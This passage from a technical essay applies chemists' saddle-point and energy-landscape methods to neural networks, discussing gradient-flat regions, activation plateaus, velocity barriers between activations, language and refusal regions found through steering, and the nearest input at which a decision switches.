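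Frye and colleagues then ran a practical Newton method 100 times on the loss of a small network trained to reproduce shrunken images of handwritten digits. After 500 steps, 14% of the runs had probably reached a true zero-slope point, 28% had stopped in a gradient-flat region, and the rest had done neither. Ninety-nine of the runs passed through at least one point where half or more of the gradient lay in flat directions. Gradient size alone does not distinguish gradient-flat regions from true zero-slope points, because one run that stopped in a flat region had a squared gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, lower than any they saw during ordinary training of the network. The same method worked well on a network without nonlinear functions, where the zero-slope points are known.

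The networks were tiny, but larger ones tend to have more flat directions, so Frye and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with size. Chemical physicists had already run into it. Some proposed minimising the gradient's size in the 1970s and again in the 2000s, and others pointed out the flaw both times.

The dimer method avoids this problem. It reverses one component of the force, which leaves the force's length unchanged, so it stops only where the force is zero. On the example above, which has no saddle, a dimer would keep climbing until it hit the program's energy limit, and the user would at least see that it had failed. The method is weaker when many directions are equally soft, because the choice of softest direction is then arbitrary and reversing the force along it may not lead to a saddle.

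One remedy is high-index saddle dynamics, which reverses the force along the k softest directions instead of one. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of high-index saddle dynamics for degenerate saddle points on critical manifolds*, proved that this converges to a surface of connected saddles if it starts close enough. If the saddles have s descending and m flat directions, it converges for any k from s to s + m, because the force has almost no component along the flat directions and reversing it there does little. They tested the method on a network with six hidden neurons and 18 parameters, near saddles with five descending, five flat and eight rising directions, and every k from 5 to 10 converged. The plain version was slow, and an accelerated one took about 5,000 steps to bring the gradient down to 10⁻¹⁵. Yin, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Hybrid Newton–BFGS High-index Saddle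 Dynamics for Accelerating Saddle-point Searches*, speed it up further by estimating the curvature in all directions as the search proceeds. However, Luo and colleagues started their search from a slightly disturbed saddle that they had constructed themselves. The guarantee for the algorithm in *A Stochastic Algorithm for Searching Saddle Points with Convergence Guarantee* (2025), which uses random estimates, also requires a start close to the saddle. Finding an unknown saddle from far away is harder.

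### Lines of saddles and minima at infinity

Some of the flat directions come from duplicated neurons. Suppose a hidden neuron in a trained network has output weight a, and we replace it with two copies whose output weights are γa and (1 − γ)a. These add up to a, so the network computes the same function for every γ, and the loss is constant along an infinite straight line. Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000 that if the original network was at a zero-slope point, every point on the line also has zero slope. Martinelli and colleagues found that in very small networks without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), training ended on such a line in 10–30% of runs. With bias terms, almost all of these lines consisted of saddles, which training leaves easily.

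The same researchers found something else running parallel to the lines. In a channel to infinity, the incoming weights of two neurons approach each other while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Let the two neurons have incoming weights w + εΔ and w − εΔ, and output weights of about a/2ε and −a/2ε. As ε shrinks, their sum becomes the derivative of the activation function (the nonlinear function σ that each neuron applies):

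(a/2ε)[σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)] → a(Δ·x) σ′(w·x)

This is a linear function multiplied by a gate, which a single ordinary neuron cannot compute. The network gets closer and closer to it but reaches it only at infinity.

Descent along the channel is extremely slow. As ε shrinks, the output weights grow as 1/ε, the loss approaches its limit as ε², and the slope falls as ε³. Martinelli and colleagues never got 1/ε beyond a few hundred, even by following the gradient accurately. Ordinary training stalls near the entrance, so the result looks like a flat minimum with finite weights. In their regression tasks, a substantial fraction of training runs ended in channels, more often when the target function was rougher, with losses similar to those at ordinary minima. They tested networks with smooth activation functions, and how common channels are in large models remains open.

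Chemists see a milder case of this when a molecule breaks apart. Its energy levels off as the fragments separate, and they treat the separated fragments as a state. With a network, the tester may not notice that the end state is a point on a long slope. In that case, an elastic band has an end image that is not at a minimum. The harmonic rate formula is affected more, because it multiplies the vibration frequencies at the minimum, and a flat direction has a frequency of zero. The rising-level method still works, since it only involves checking whether two points are connected below a given height.

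### Small and regularised networks

Chemists' methods for mapping energy landscapes work well on neural networks when the loss has no flat directions. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used programs written for molecules to map the losses of networks with up to six hidden neurons. One program collected minima by making random jumps and descending after each. Another stretched elastic bands between the minima and refined the highest points on the bands into saddles. The researchers wanted a nearly complete catalogue of minima, saddles and the paths between them, and separate runs that found the same saddle gave consistent connections.

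To make the surface suitable for the method, they first had to add a penalty on large weights to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. It had to cover every weight, including the bias terms, because otherwise the Hessian had zero eigenvalues. They also had to tighten the programs' tolerances, since one saddle lay only 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ above its minimum. As λ increased, minima merged with saddles and vanished, leaving only two minima for six hidden neurons at λ = 0.01. Because the penalty changes the surface, a barrier on the regularised surface may not exist on the original.

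Regularisation can also produce something close to a physical phase transition. Suppose that one solution has an error of 0.1 and a squared weight length of 100, and another has an error of 0.4 and a squared weight length of 64. If the loss is the error plus β times the squared length, their losses are 0.1 + 100β and 0.4 + 64β, which are equal at about β = 0.0083. Below this value the more accurate solution has the lower loss, and above it the one with smaller weights does. If the error surface bulges upward between them, a ridge in the loss separates the two solutions, and the best solution jumps from one to the other as β crosses this value.

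Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, gradually raised β while training networks to recognise handwritten digits. The error jumped prominently five times, and at each jump the networks lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks that started from different minima produced matching curves. Close to one transition, a curvature of the error surface turned negative, as the theory predicts. The jump usually comes somewhat after the point where the old and new solutions tie, because the network stays in the old solution for a while during training, much as water can be heated slightly past its boiling point without boiling. Ersoy and colleagues also found nearly flat paths between their best networks, so a surface can have sharp transitions in one direction and no barriers in another.

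### Are saddles more common than minima?

At a minimum, the surface curves upward in every direction. If each of N directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance that a zero-slope point is a minimum would be 1 in 2^N, or about 1 in 10³⁰ for N = 100. Curvatures are not independent, but *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) reviews results for random functions that lead to the same conclusion. *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (2014) describes one of these results, by Bray and Dean. For almost all zero-slope points, the share of descending directions rises with height, so the high points are saddles and the minima are near the bottom.

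*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) reaches a compatible result by modelling the loss with an equation from the physics of disordered magnets. In that model, saddles with many descending directions occur only above a certain loss level. In the lowest band, where training ends up, minima outnumber saddles by a factor that grows exponentially with network size. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) studies phase retrieval, the task of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their sign or phase. Its theory also places the zero-slope points in a well-defined band of loss values.

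Tests on real networks are less convincing than the theory. Early tests plotted loss against the share of descending directions and found the predicted curve. Frye and colleagues reproduced the curve from points that mostly did not have zero slope. The few true zero-slope points they found had a very different relationship between loss and curvature. They also cite a proof that bad local minima exist for almost all overparameterised networks, meaning those with more weights than the task needs. The XOR catalogue by Mehta and colleagues is better evidence because the search was close to exhaustive. It found that the ratio of saddles to minima grew rapidly with the number of hidden neurons, but the largest network had only six hidden neurons.

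The same growth is well known for molecules, so networks differ from them here only in degree. The growth prevents a full catalogue of the saddles, and repeated dimer searches return only a sample, biased by where they start. It does not affect an elastic band between two known states. A search for switching inputs can mostly ignore it, because a switching point is usually not a saddle of the margin.

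### Noise and rates

A network's input has no thermal motion, so the height of a barrier does not determine a crossing rate the way it does for a molecule. The same image gives the same scores every time, so the committor of a single pass is either 0 or 1.

Training does involve noise, because stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. To a first approximation, the noise acts like a temperature proportional to the learning rate (the step size) divided by the batch size. Di Carlo and colleagues use this analogy, but point out that the noise in deep networks is neither Gaussian nor fully random from step to step, and that its strength depends on the local curvature. They also divide the learning rate by five on four occasions in their standard training run, which lowers the effective temperature 625-fold, so the system has little chance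 to reach equilibrium.

They also found that a path without a barrier can be very hard to follow. They built elastic-band paths between networks trained on CIFAR-10. The loss was often lower along the paths than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. They then placed networks partway along a path and continued training, returning the weights to the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back towards the nearest end, even when this slightly raised the loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates.

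A simple model shows why. Let the energy be ½c(y)x². The valley floor, x = 0, is level in y, but the steepness of the walls, c, varies with y. At temperature T, the probability of finding the system at y is proportional to the integral of exp(−c(y)x²/2T) over x, which is proportional to 1/√c(y). The system therefore spends half as much time where the walls are four times as steep. This is equivalent to an extra energy of ½T ln c(y) (the paper's own formula lacks the ½). The effect of one direction is small, but a network has many directions. If the walls become twice as steep in 100 directions at once, the probability is multiplied by 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. This factor doesn't depend on temperature, so in this model heating the system makes it move faster but no more likely to be in the narrow stretch. An ordinary energy barrier, by contrast, matters less as the temperature rises.

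Physicists call this an entropic barrier, and it also occurs in molecules. It is why a wide pass can carry more crossings than a lower, narrow one. For networks it may be the larger of the two effects. In the experiments with partly shared training, the bump in curvature persisted after the networks had shared enough training for the bump in the loss to disappear. The evidence comes from image classifiers, and the methods used to construct the paths may have favoured certain kinds of path.

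The harmonic rate formula therefore fails for training, and an instanton calculation would need a realistic model of the noise. The committor can still be used, and it also applies to a language model writing text, where it is the probability that the text ends in behaviour B. The randomness there comes from sampling tokens. A text only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state and never reaches the equilibrium that transition state theory assumes, but this probability is still well defined.

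### Changing the coordinates

Suppose we describe the same surface E with new coordinates u, where x = φ(u) and the change is smooth and reversible. By the chain rule, the new gradient is Jᵀ∇E, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ, and it is zero exactly where the old one was. At those points the new Hessian, JᵀHJ, has the same number of negative eigenvalues as the old Hessian H, so minima remain minima and first-order saddles remain first-order saddles. The height at each point doesn't change either, so barriers keep their height.

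Steepest-descent paths depend on the choice of coordinates. On E = x² + y², the steepest path from (1, 1) runs straight to the origin. If we measure y in units twice as large, so that y = 2v, the energy becomes x² + 4v², and the steepest path from the same point follows v = ½x⁴, which is y = x⁴ in the old coordinates. Basin boundaries also depend on the coordinates, as does the minimum energy path, which consists of steepest descents from the saddle.

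A change of units can even make a failed search succeed. In the double well E = (x² − 1)² + 2y², a dimer that started at the minimum moved along y and missed the saddle. If y = 2v, the curvature along v is 16, while the curvature along x is at most 8 between the two minima. The softest direction is now x, which leads to the saddle.

In chemistry, the atoms' masses fix the relevant scale, and the vibration frequencies in the rate formula are the same in any coordinates. A network's weights have no masses. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that outputs max(0, z). Multiplying the weights entering such a neuron by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but for a squared error it makes the curvature along the output weight 100 times larger. Dinh and colleagues used such rescalings in 2017 to argue that the sharpness of a minimum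 need not indicate how well the network generalises. Di Carlo and colleagues answer that training takes its steps in the actual weights, so the curvature in those coordinates does govern its path. This defence is sound for studying training, but it doesn't help a tester who is free to choose how to search.

The nearest point on the switching set depends on the coordinates used for the inputs, although the set itself does not. For the margin x₁ + 2x₂ − 3, the switching point nearest the origin is (0.6, 1.2). If we record x₂ in units ten times smaller, the nearest switching point becomes roughly (2.88, 0.06) in the original units. The first answer changes mostly x₂, the second almost only x₁, and neither is more correct. A claim about the smallest change that flips a decision therefore needs a stated measure of size, such as pixel values, distance between activations, or number of words replaced.

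### Kinks and tokens

The chemists' methods assume a smooth surface. A ReLU network is continuous, but its slope jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. The function |x|, which is the sum of two ReLUs, has its minimum at 0, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1, so no point has zero slope. Frye and colleagues note that such losses need not have any zero-slope points, though they may have gradient-flat regions.

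The problem is more severe when the surface is a function of the input. In a classifier whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, the margin is a linear function of the input within each piece, so its Hessian is zero there. Every such point is gradient-flat, and a Newton search for saddles cannot take its first step. A dimer measures a curvature of zero if both copies lie in the same piece. If they straddle the kink in |x|, it measures 2/δ, which is 200 for a separation δ of 0.01 and 2,000 for 0.001, so the result depends mainly on the separation chosen. An elastic band works better because it needs only gradients, though its climbing image may jump back and forth across a kink. Draxler and colleagues, whose networks had such kinks, relied on evaluating the loss at many points along each path. Ersoy and colleagues chose a smooth activation function to avoid the issue, and Mehta and colleagues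 also used one, so the strongest cases for the analogy come from smooth networks.

Text is not continuous at all, so a saddle in the space of token vectors may correspond to no possible prompt.

We can still define paths if we count the replacement of one token as a step. The earlier definition of a pass then carries over, with sequences of replacements instead of continuous paths. Searching these paths is hard because a 20-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 151,936, has about three million neighbours that differ in one token, and the gradient only roughly predicts which of them lower the score. Monte Carlo methods, which propose a random change and accept or reject it by its score, need no gradient and work on text as they do on atoms. The committor requires only a model that can continue the text and a way to tell which behaviour the continuation shows.

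## Do trained networks have separate regimes with sharp borders?

Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments that gradually change a language model's activations, which can vary smoothly, unlike text. Researchers record the activations for two prompts, move from one set to the other in small steps, and run the remaining layers at each step. If the network has separate regimes with sharp borders, its output should stay almost the same at first, change quickly, and then stay almost the same again. If it doesn't, the output should drift at a roughly steady rate.

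### Moving an activation step by step

In an early experiment, described in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gave GPT-2 small ten-token texts and rotated the last token's activation at an early layer in a random direction, keeping its length constant. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This flat stretch was missing when they started from a randomly generated vector instead of a real activation. They called the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

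They were looking for signs of error correction. Many researchers believe that language models represent more features, such as "this text is in French", than an activation has dimensions, which they call superposition. The directions for these features cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature leaves weak false signals along others. These errors pile up from layer to layer unless the network suppresses weak signals and keeps strong ones. A network that did this would have plateaus, because it would suppress small pushes along with the noise.

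A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation. In this view, a model that predicts well has to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its output should change fairly little around ordinary activations, with or without superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel also warned that some of their results might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations that no text produces.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between the activations of two real prompts. In the simplest version, the prompts differ only in their last word, for example "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Let A and B be the activations of the last token after the first layer. They replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured the distance d(α)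 between the resulting final activation and the original one. In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, d(α) stayed flat, rose steeply and then flattened again for three pairs of dissimilar prompts. The gap between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve, so the predicted word also changed at the jump.

For three pairs of similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "mist" and "dust", the plots of d(α)/d(1) were nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues take this as a sign that similar prompts share one region. A straight line means that the output changes steadily relative to its total change, which may be small.

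The next experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The median curve was steeper in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and grew steeper during training. In untrained models with random weights it was almost straight, so the borders come from training, not from the network's design. Replacing only the last token's activation weakens the test a little, because for unrelated passages the end point combines the last token of one text with the earlier tokens of another, which no real prompt would produce.

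The median could be steeper because each border becomes sharper, or because more pairs of passages end up on different sides of a border. To distinguish these, Janiak and colleagues coloured flat slices through activation space by how similar the model's output at each point was to its outputs at three real activations. Early in training the colours blended smoothly. Later they formed solid patches with sharp edges, and in a few slices a patch seemed to split in two, so both changes may happen.

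These patches are much larger than the linear pieces of a network with kinks. On a path that crossed a single border, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. The researchers describe this as indirect evidence of the regions' size, because nobody has counted or measured the regions. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. A later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may be limited to a particular version or way of measuring.

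### Where the plateaus come from

In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied how the borders form in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They moved an activation between two prompts as before, but recorded the curve after every later layer instead of only at the end. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the jump between them a little steeper. The sharpness of the border depended mainly on the number of layers between the changed activation and the measurement, although early layers contributed more than late ones.

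They then froze one type of component at a time by fixing its output at its average over all the steps. Freezing the attention outputs had little effect, but freezing the outputs of the feed-forward steps removed the plateaus completely. The sensitivity of the feed-forward steps to their input also spiked at the point on the path where the output jumped. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, turned out to be unnecessary, since a version of the model without it gave almost the same curves. But that version was fine-tuned from the original, so it may have inherited the original's structure. The post covers a single model, and for some pairs of prompts the model had no plateaus at all.

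A simple example shows how many mild steps can add up to a sharp border. Let x be an activation's position along a line, with typical activations at −1 and 1, and suppose that every layer applies the same rule:

x → x + 0.2(x − x³)

In this example, each layer takes the same small downhill step on the double well (x² − 1)². Each step multiplies distances by 1.2 near x = 0 and by 0.6 near −1 and 1. The total stretching at x = 0 is a factor of 4.3 after eight layers, 18 after sixteen and 342 after thirty-two. An activation that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.40 after eight layers and 0.92 after sixteen. Each layer's effect is gradual and the border stays at x = 0, but the range of inputs with intermediate outputs narrows with depth. The layers of a real network all differ, so the example shows only how sharpness can build up over layers.

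### Does the network favour particular directions?

If plateaus are a form of error correction, a push along the direction of a single feature should break through the plateau sooner than an equal push spread over several features, because it looks like a real signal. Heimersheim and Mendel first seemed to find something like this in 2024, when pushes towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushes in random directions. Lee and Heimersheim then introduced a fairer baseline of random directions in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying that this baseline might explain most of the difference.

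Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared directions with mixtures of the same directions. They rotated an activation at an early layer and recorded the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest rotation at which the effect on a late layer passes a threshold. Suppose that this angle is α₁ along one direction and α₂ along another. For a mixture with mixing angle φ, they fitted the plateau-breaking angle α to

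(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

If p = 2, the plateau's border is an ellipse, and once the axes have the same scale, a mixture of directions leaves the plateau at the same perturbation size as its components. If p is larger, the border bulges outwards, so mixtures need a larger perturbation. As p grows without limit, the border approaches a square, and each direction has an independent threshold.

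The researchers built candidate feature directions by subtracting average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Across 318 pairs of these directions in Gemma-2-9B, the mean of p was 2.42 and the median 2.30. Three kinds of control directions, including random ones, had means of 2.03 to 2.05. In five other models, the candidate directions also had values of p above 2.

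The effect is consistent but small. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives a required push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for either one alone, which is about 5% more at p = 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is higher because their candidate directions only approximate the model's own. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. But even p = 3.4 would raise the required push by only 15%. They also acknowledge that plateaus might be unrelated to error correction. For example, natural activations may lie near a surface of fewer dimensions, and the layers may return small deviations to it.

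In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. These artificial activations did not have plateaus like those of real ones. If the layers respond differently to activations from real text than to close imitations, they should also stretch the space around the two differently.

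### Velocity barriers

Finlayson and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a circular path through an activation x:

γ(θ) = |x|(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, u is a unit vector at right angles to it, and θ is the angle travelled from x. Moving along the circle changes the vector's direction but not its length. They passed every point of the circle through a block of one or more layers and measured how fast the output moves as θ increases. Relative to other parts of the circle, the layers bring neighbouring points together where this speed is low and spread them apart where it is high.

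They compared natural activations, taken from random positions in ordinary documents, with two kinds of synthetic activations. "Gaussian" vectors had the same mean and covariance as the natural activations, and "shuffled" vectors mixed coordinates from different natural activations. Both kinds look natural by simple statistical measures.

On a circle through a single activation, speed looks much the same for natural and synthetic vectors. They differ on a circle through two activations, after several layers. Between two natural activations, the speed rises to a peak, which Finlayson and colleagues call a velocity barrier. Two synthetic activations usually share one wide low-speed area with no peak between them. Finlayson and colleagues checked this on 128 new pairs by finding the low point of speed near each activation and measuring the height of the peak between the two, counting it as zero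 if there was none.

The AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B ranged from 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic vector. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, so guessing would give 0.5. This is good evidence that the layers keep real activations apart, but weaker evidence of separate regimes of behaviour. The activations came from random positions, so most pairs probably represent different words, and the barriers may mainly separate one word from another. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as the same token in slightly different contexts.

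They also removed the context in some experiments, so that attention could use only the current token and a marker for the start of the text. This isolates the feed-forward steps, which Shinkle and Heimersheim had identified as the source of plateaus. However, a model reading real text always has context. They repeated one measurement with the context intact, how much the length of each activation grows from layer to layer, and found similar profiles.

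The growth in activations' length gave some further evidence of error correction. Natural activations usually become longer as they pass through the layers, while synthetic ones often shrink at first. When the researchers inserted synthetic vectors partway through Llama, the vectors' growth gradually approached that of natural activations. However, growth is a single number, so two activations can have the same growth and differ in everything else.

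A velocity barrier is only a place where the output changes quickly. Despite its name, it has little in common with an energy barrier, because an activation does not need to overcome anything to be there and the height of the peak can't be used to calculate a crossing rate.

### Refusals and languages

The speed measures how fast an activation at a later layer changes, and a fast change may only take the model from one polite opening to another, or between two words that mean the same thing. To tell whether a border marks a change of behaviour, one has to compare what the model writes on each side.

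For refusals, the evidence comes from maps made from a few prompts. Finlayson and colleagues took the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct as one axis and a random direction as the other, and coloured each point by how much the layers stretched the space around it. For an answer to "Why is the sky blue?", every token's activation lay in a deep low-stretch area, and many tokens had a second, shallower one in the refusal direction. For a refused harmful question, the pattern was reversed. When they triggered a refusal by moving the first token of the harmless answer into the refusal region, most later tokens also had activations on that side. This was expected because the text had by then become a refusal, so the maps do not show whether the region caused the later tokens or only reflects them.

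The language experiments are more informative because the script of a single token usually shows which language the model is using. The researchers averaged the activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B over Wikipedia pages in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between these averages as directions. Maps along these directions had three low-stretch areas, one for each language, and the English area was by far the largest. The researchers also moved activations along the English–Chinese direction, with the context removed, and recorded the most likely next token at each point. These tokens were English in one low-speed area and Chinese in the other, and the switch happened between the two areas.

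Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a similar imbalance in two smaller models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, by a different method: steering them along a direction that separates two languages and scoring the text they wrote. At layer 18 of the Qwen model, strong steering towards Chinese made 99% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 3% when steering equally strongly in a random direction. Steering from Chinese to English was easier than the reverse. Removing the language direction at the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters in answers to Chinese prompts from 89% to 18%, and the text mostly became English.

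A large English region would explain all of this, but Srivastav's results also vary by layer. In the Qwen model, steering from English to Chinese had little effect in early layers and met a bottleneck at layer 12, but worked well in layers 17 to 23. The bottleneck was absent when steering from Chinese to English and in the Llama model. Steering from English to Spanish worked best in layers 5–7 and 17–21. So the distance to a border at one layer is a poor guide to the distance at another.

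### Steering into a basin

If steering works by moving an activation into another region, the best steering strength should land it inside that region. A fixed strength would sometimes stop short and sometimes go too far. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with steering from English to Chinese. For each token, their adaptive method finds the low-speed area around the activation, then moves the activation to the deepest low point in speed along the steering direction. If the only other low point is in the opposite direction, which usually means that the output is already Chinese, the method does nothing.

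They compared it with the plain difference between the two averages, with a fixed strength that they had tuned on 1,000 tokens, and with an "oracle" that tries different strengths for each token and keeps the best. The two test sets had 10,000 tokens each. One came from English Wikipedia, like the text used to build and tune the steering vector, and the other came from general web text, which they call out of distribution. The table gives the share of cases in which the most likely next token was non-Chinese or Chinese. Tokens that belong to no particular language, such as punctuation, make up the rest.

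| Steering strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Tuned, fixed | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

The paper's headline result, a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens, is for web text, where their share fell from 8.18% to 6.61%. On Wikipedia it fell from 11.18% to 10.55%, a reduction of about 6%. The adaptive method closed 37% of the remaining gap to the best result that any choice of strength could achieve on web text, but only 9% on Wikipedia. All the differences between methods were statistically significant.

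The result supports the geometric account, because the method chooses its strength from the speed profile alone and still does better than a strength tuned on outputs. The larger gain on unfamiliar text is also consistent with the regions belonging to the model and not to the tuning data. However, the table includes no other method that adapts the strength to each token, so some of the gain may come from the adaptation itself and not from using speed to guide it. The gap to the oracle on Wikipedia also shows that the strength with the lowest speed is often not the best one.

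### Graded and irregular responses

Whether a model's response looks abrupt can depend on which control is varied. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method for making a model follow instructions more closely and compares two ways to strengthen it. Increasing a scaling factor changed the model's internal state almost at once and then had little further effect, like an on/off switch. Applying the method to more layers of the same model changed the state smoothly.

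A network can also respond smoothly as a single control varies. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) studies sentences from which a listener may infer more than the words state, as when "some" suggests "not all". As the steering strength varied, the model's preference for the stronger reading changed gradually, by an amount that differed between sentences. This preference is a measure of the model's internal representation, so it may change gradually even where the model's final answer flips.

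Conversely, an S-shaped response does not prove that basins exist. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived one from a simplified model that has no basins. They also found a maximum useful strength, beyond which the output may hardly depend on the prompt. Moving an activation further in the right direction can therefore take it out of every regime that resembles normal text.

The most serious complication is that the same steering vector can have opposite effects on different inputs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues propose a geometric cause. Their loss is −log p, where p is the probability of a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "I" at the start of a refusal. The steering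 Hessian is the Hessian of this loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over inputs. The sharp directions are those in which the average loss curves most strongly.

The researchers estimated the 15 sharpest directions for each of 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer (three models, with four behaviours and three layers each). The largest curvature was at least 50 times the smallest, and in one case 3,727 times. When they steered along the sharp part of an ordinary steering vector, the unwanted token was more probable than the wanted one on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the combination.

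The upper end of this range is striking, with a rate of 100% for refusals at all three layers in Llama. The lower end means less, because the rate counts every input on which the unwanted token is ahead after steering, even if it was already ahead before, and random directions gave rates of 60–86% in most combinations.

Removing the sharp part from the steering vector gave stronger evidence. In all 25 tests on generated text, the shortened vector worked better than the original. For example, the score for positive sentiment in Mistral at layer 13 rose from 0.67 to 0.97. The sharp part was small but not negligible, since it made up 1–5% of the original vector's squared length and so was 10–22% as long.

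High curvature is partly to be expected near a border. On the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + exp(−kx)), the second derivative of −log p is k²p(1 − p), which has its maximum, k²/4, at the switching point. This maximum is 1 for a gentle border with k = 2 and 400 for a steep one with k = 40. A direction of high average curvature may therefore cross steep borders for many inputs. These borders face different ways, which is a problem for steering because a step that takes one input into the desired regime may take another out of it, and averaging over inputs hides this. Azizi and colleagues give the related explanation that later layers amplify a push along sharp directions in ways that vary erratically between inputs.

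The regions also differ between models. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as overlapping clusters, each with its own directions of variation. Gemma's clusters were mostly narrow and grouped activations by type of token, while Llama's were mostly broad and grouped them by meaning. These clusters depend on where activations lie, not on how later layers transform them, so they may not match plateaus. Still, they suggest that a border found in one model may have no counterpart in another.

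### How well does the word "basin" fit?

In its physical sense, the word requires a rule that acts repeatedly and enough time for the system to settle, as in a recurrent network. In a transformer, each layer has its own weights and acts once, and the computation ends after the last layer. In the toy example, an activation that starts at 0.01 reaches only about 0.18 after sixteen layers. With unlimited layers it would end at 1, but the network stops while the activation is still close to the border.

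A forward pass resembles a flow in some ways. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) notes that neighbouring layers have very similar states. It also plots the states of many documents, layer by layer, using two summary quantities. The paths for eight trained models lie close together and end in the same small area of the chart. However, documents with quite different activations can share that area, so the convergence does not show that individual activations settle.

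The speed measurements also do not show attraction in the strict sense, which requires distances to shrink. Finlayson and colleagues define a low-speed area by comparison with its surroundings. If the layers multiplied distances by 1.5 near two natural activations and by 4 between them, the speed profile would show two basins separated by a barrier, although neighbouring points would move apart everywhere. The inserted synthetic vectors come closer to showing attraction, because they behave more like natural ones as they pass through the layers. However, they move towards the natural region as a whole, not towards a particular stable state within it.

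Other papers use the vocabulary of basins for different processes. *In Search of Natural Features* (2026) reports that a search from over a hundred thousand starting activations in GPT-2 small always ended at one of four points. The search repeatedly adjusts a direction to raise a score for how strongly a layer amplifies large signals relative to small ones, and the network itself never performs it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) applies the term to text generation, where the model does run repeatedly on its own output. It posits one basin for correct answers and one for false ones. In a test at layer 20, intervening at a single step turned correct answers false in 58–67% of cases, while the reverse intervention succeeded in at most 29%, compared with 10% without intervention. The state is still an activation at one layer, which leaves out most of the text that determines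 the next step.

The name "basin" is therefore justified for an area that the layers compress relative to its surroundings and whose borders sharpen with depth. For the language directions, there is also direct evidence that crossing such a border changes what the model writes. A basin need not have a stable state at its centre or a barrier whose height is meaningful. Its border also depends on which layers are measured, because the compression over layers 16 to 19 may be undone or strengthened by layer 32. Finding a switching point still requires computing the margin at the output.

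## How is the switching point nearest to a given input found?

The margin measures how far one behaviour is ahead in score. The distance to the border measures how much the input has to change before the other behaviour draws level. To find that distance for an input x, one looks for the input x′ that

minimises ‖x′ − x‖ subject to g(x′) = 0

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change, usually its straight-line length. The constraint requires a tie rather than a different answer because there is no closest input with a different answer. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* points out that such inputs lie arbitrarily close to the border, so for any candidate there is a closer one. Several ties may share the smallest distance, but that distance is unique.

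### Straight borders

If the margin is linear, g(x) = w·x + b, the border is flat and the shortest route to it runs along w. The distance is |g(x)|/‖w‖, and the switching point is

x′ = x − g(x)w/‖w‖²

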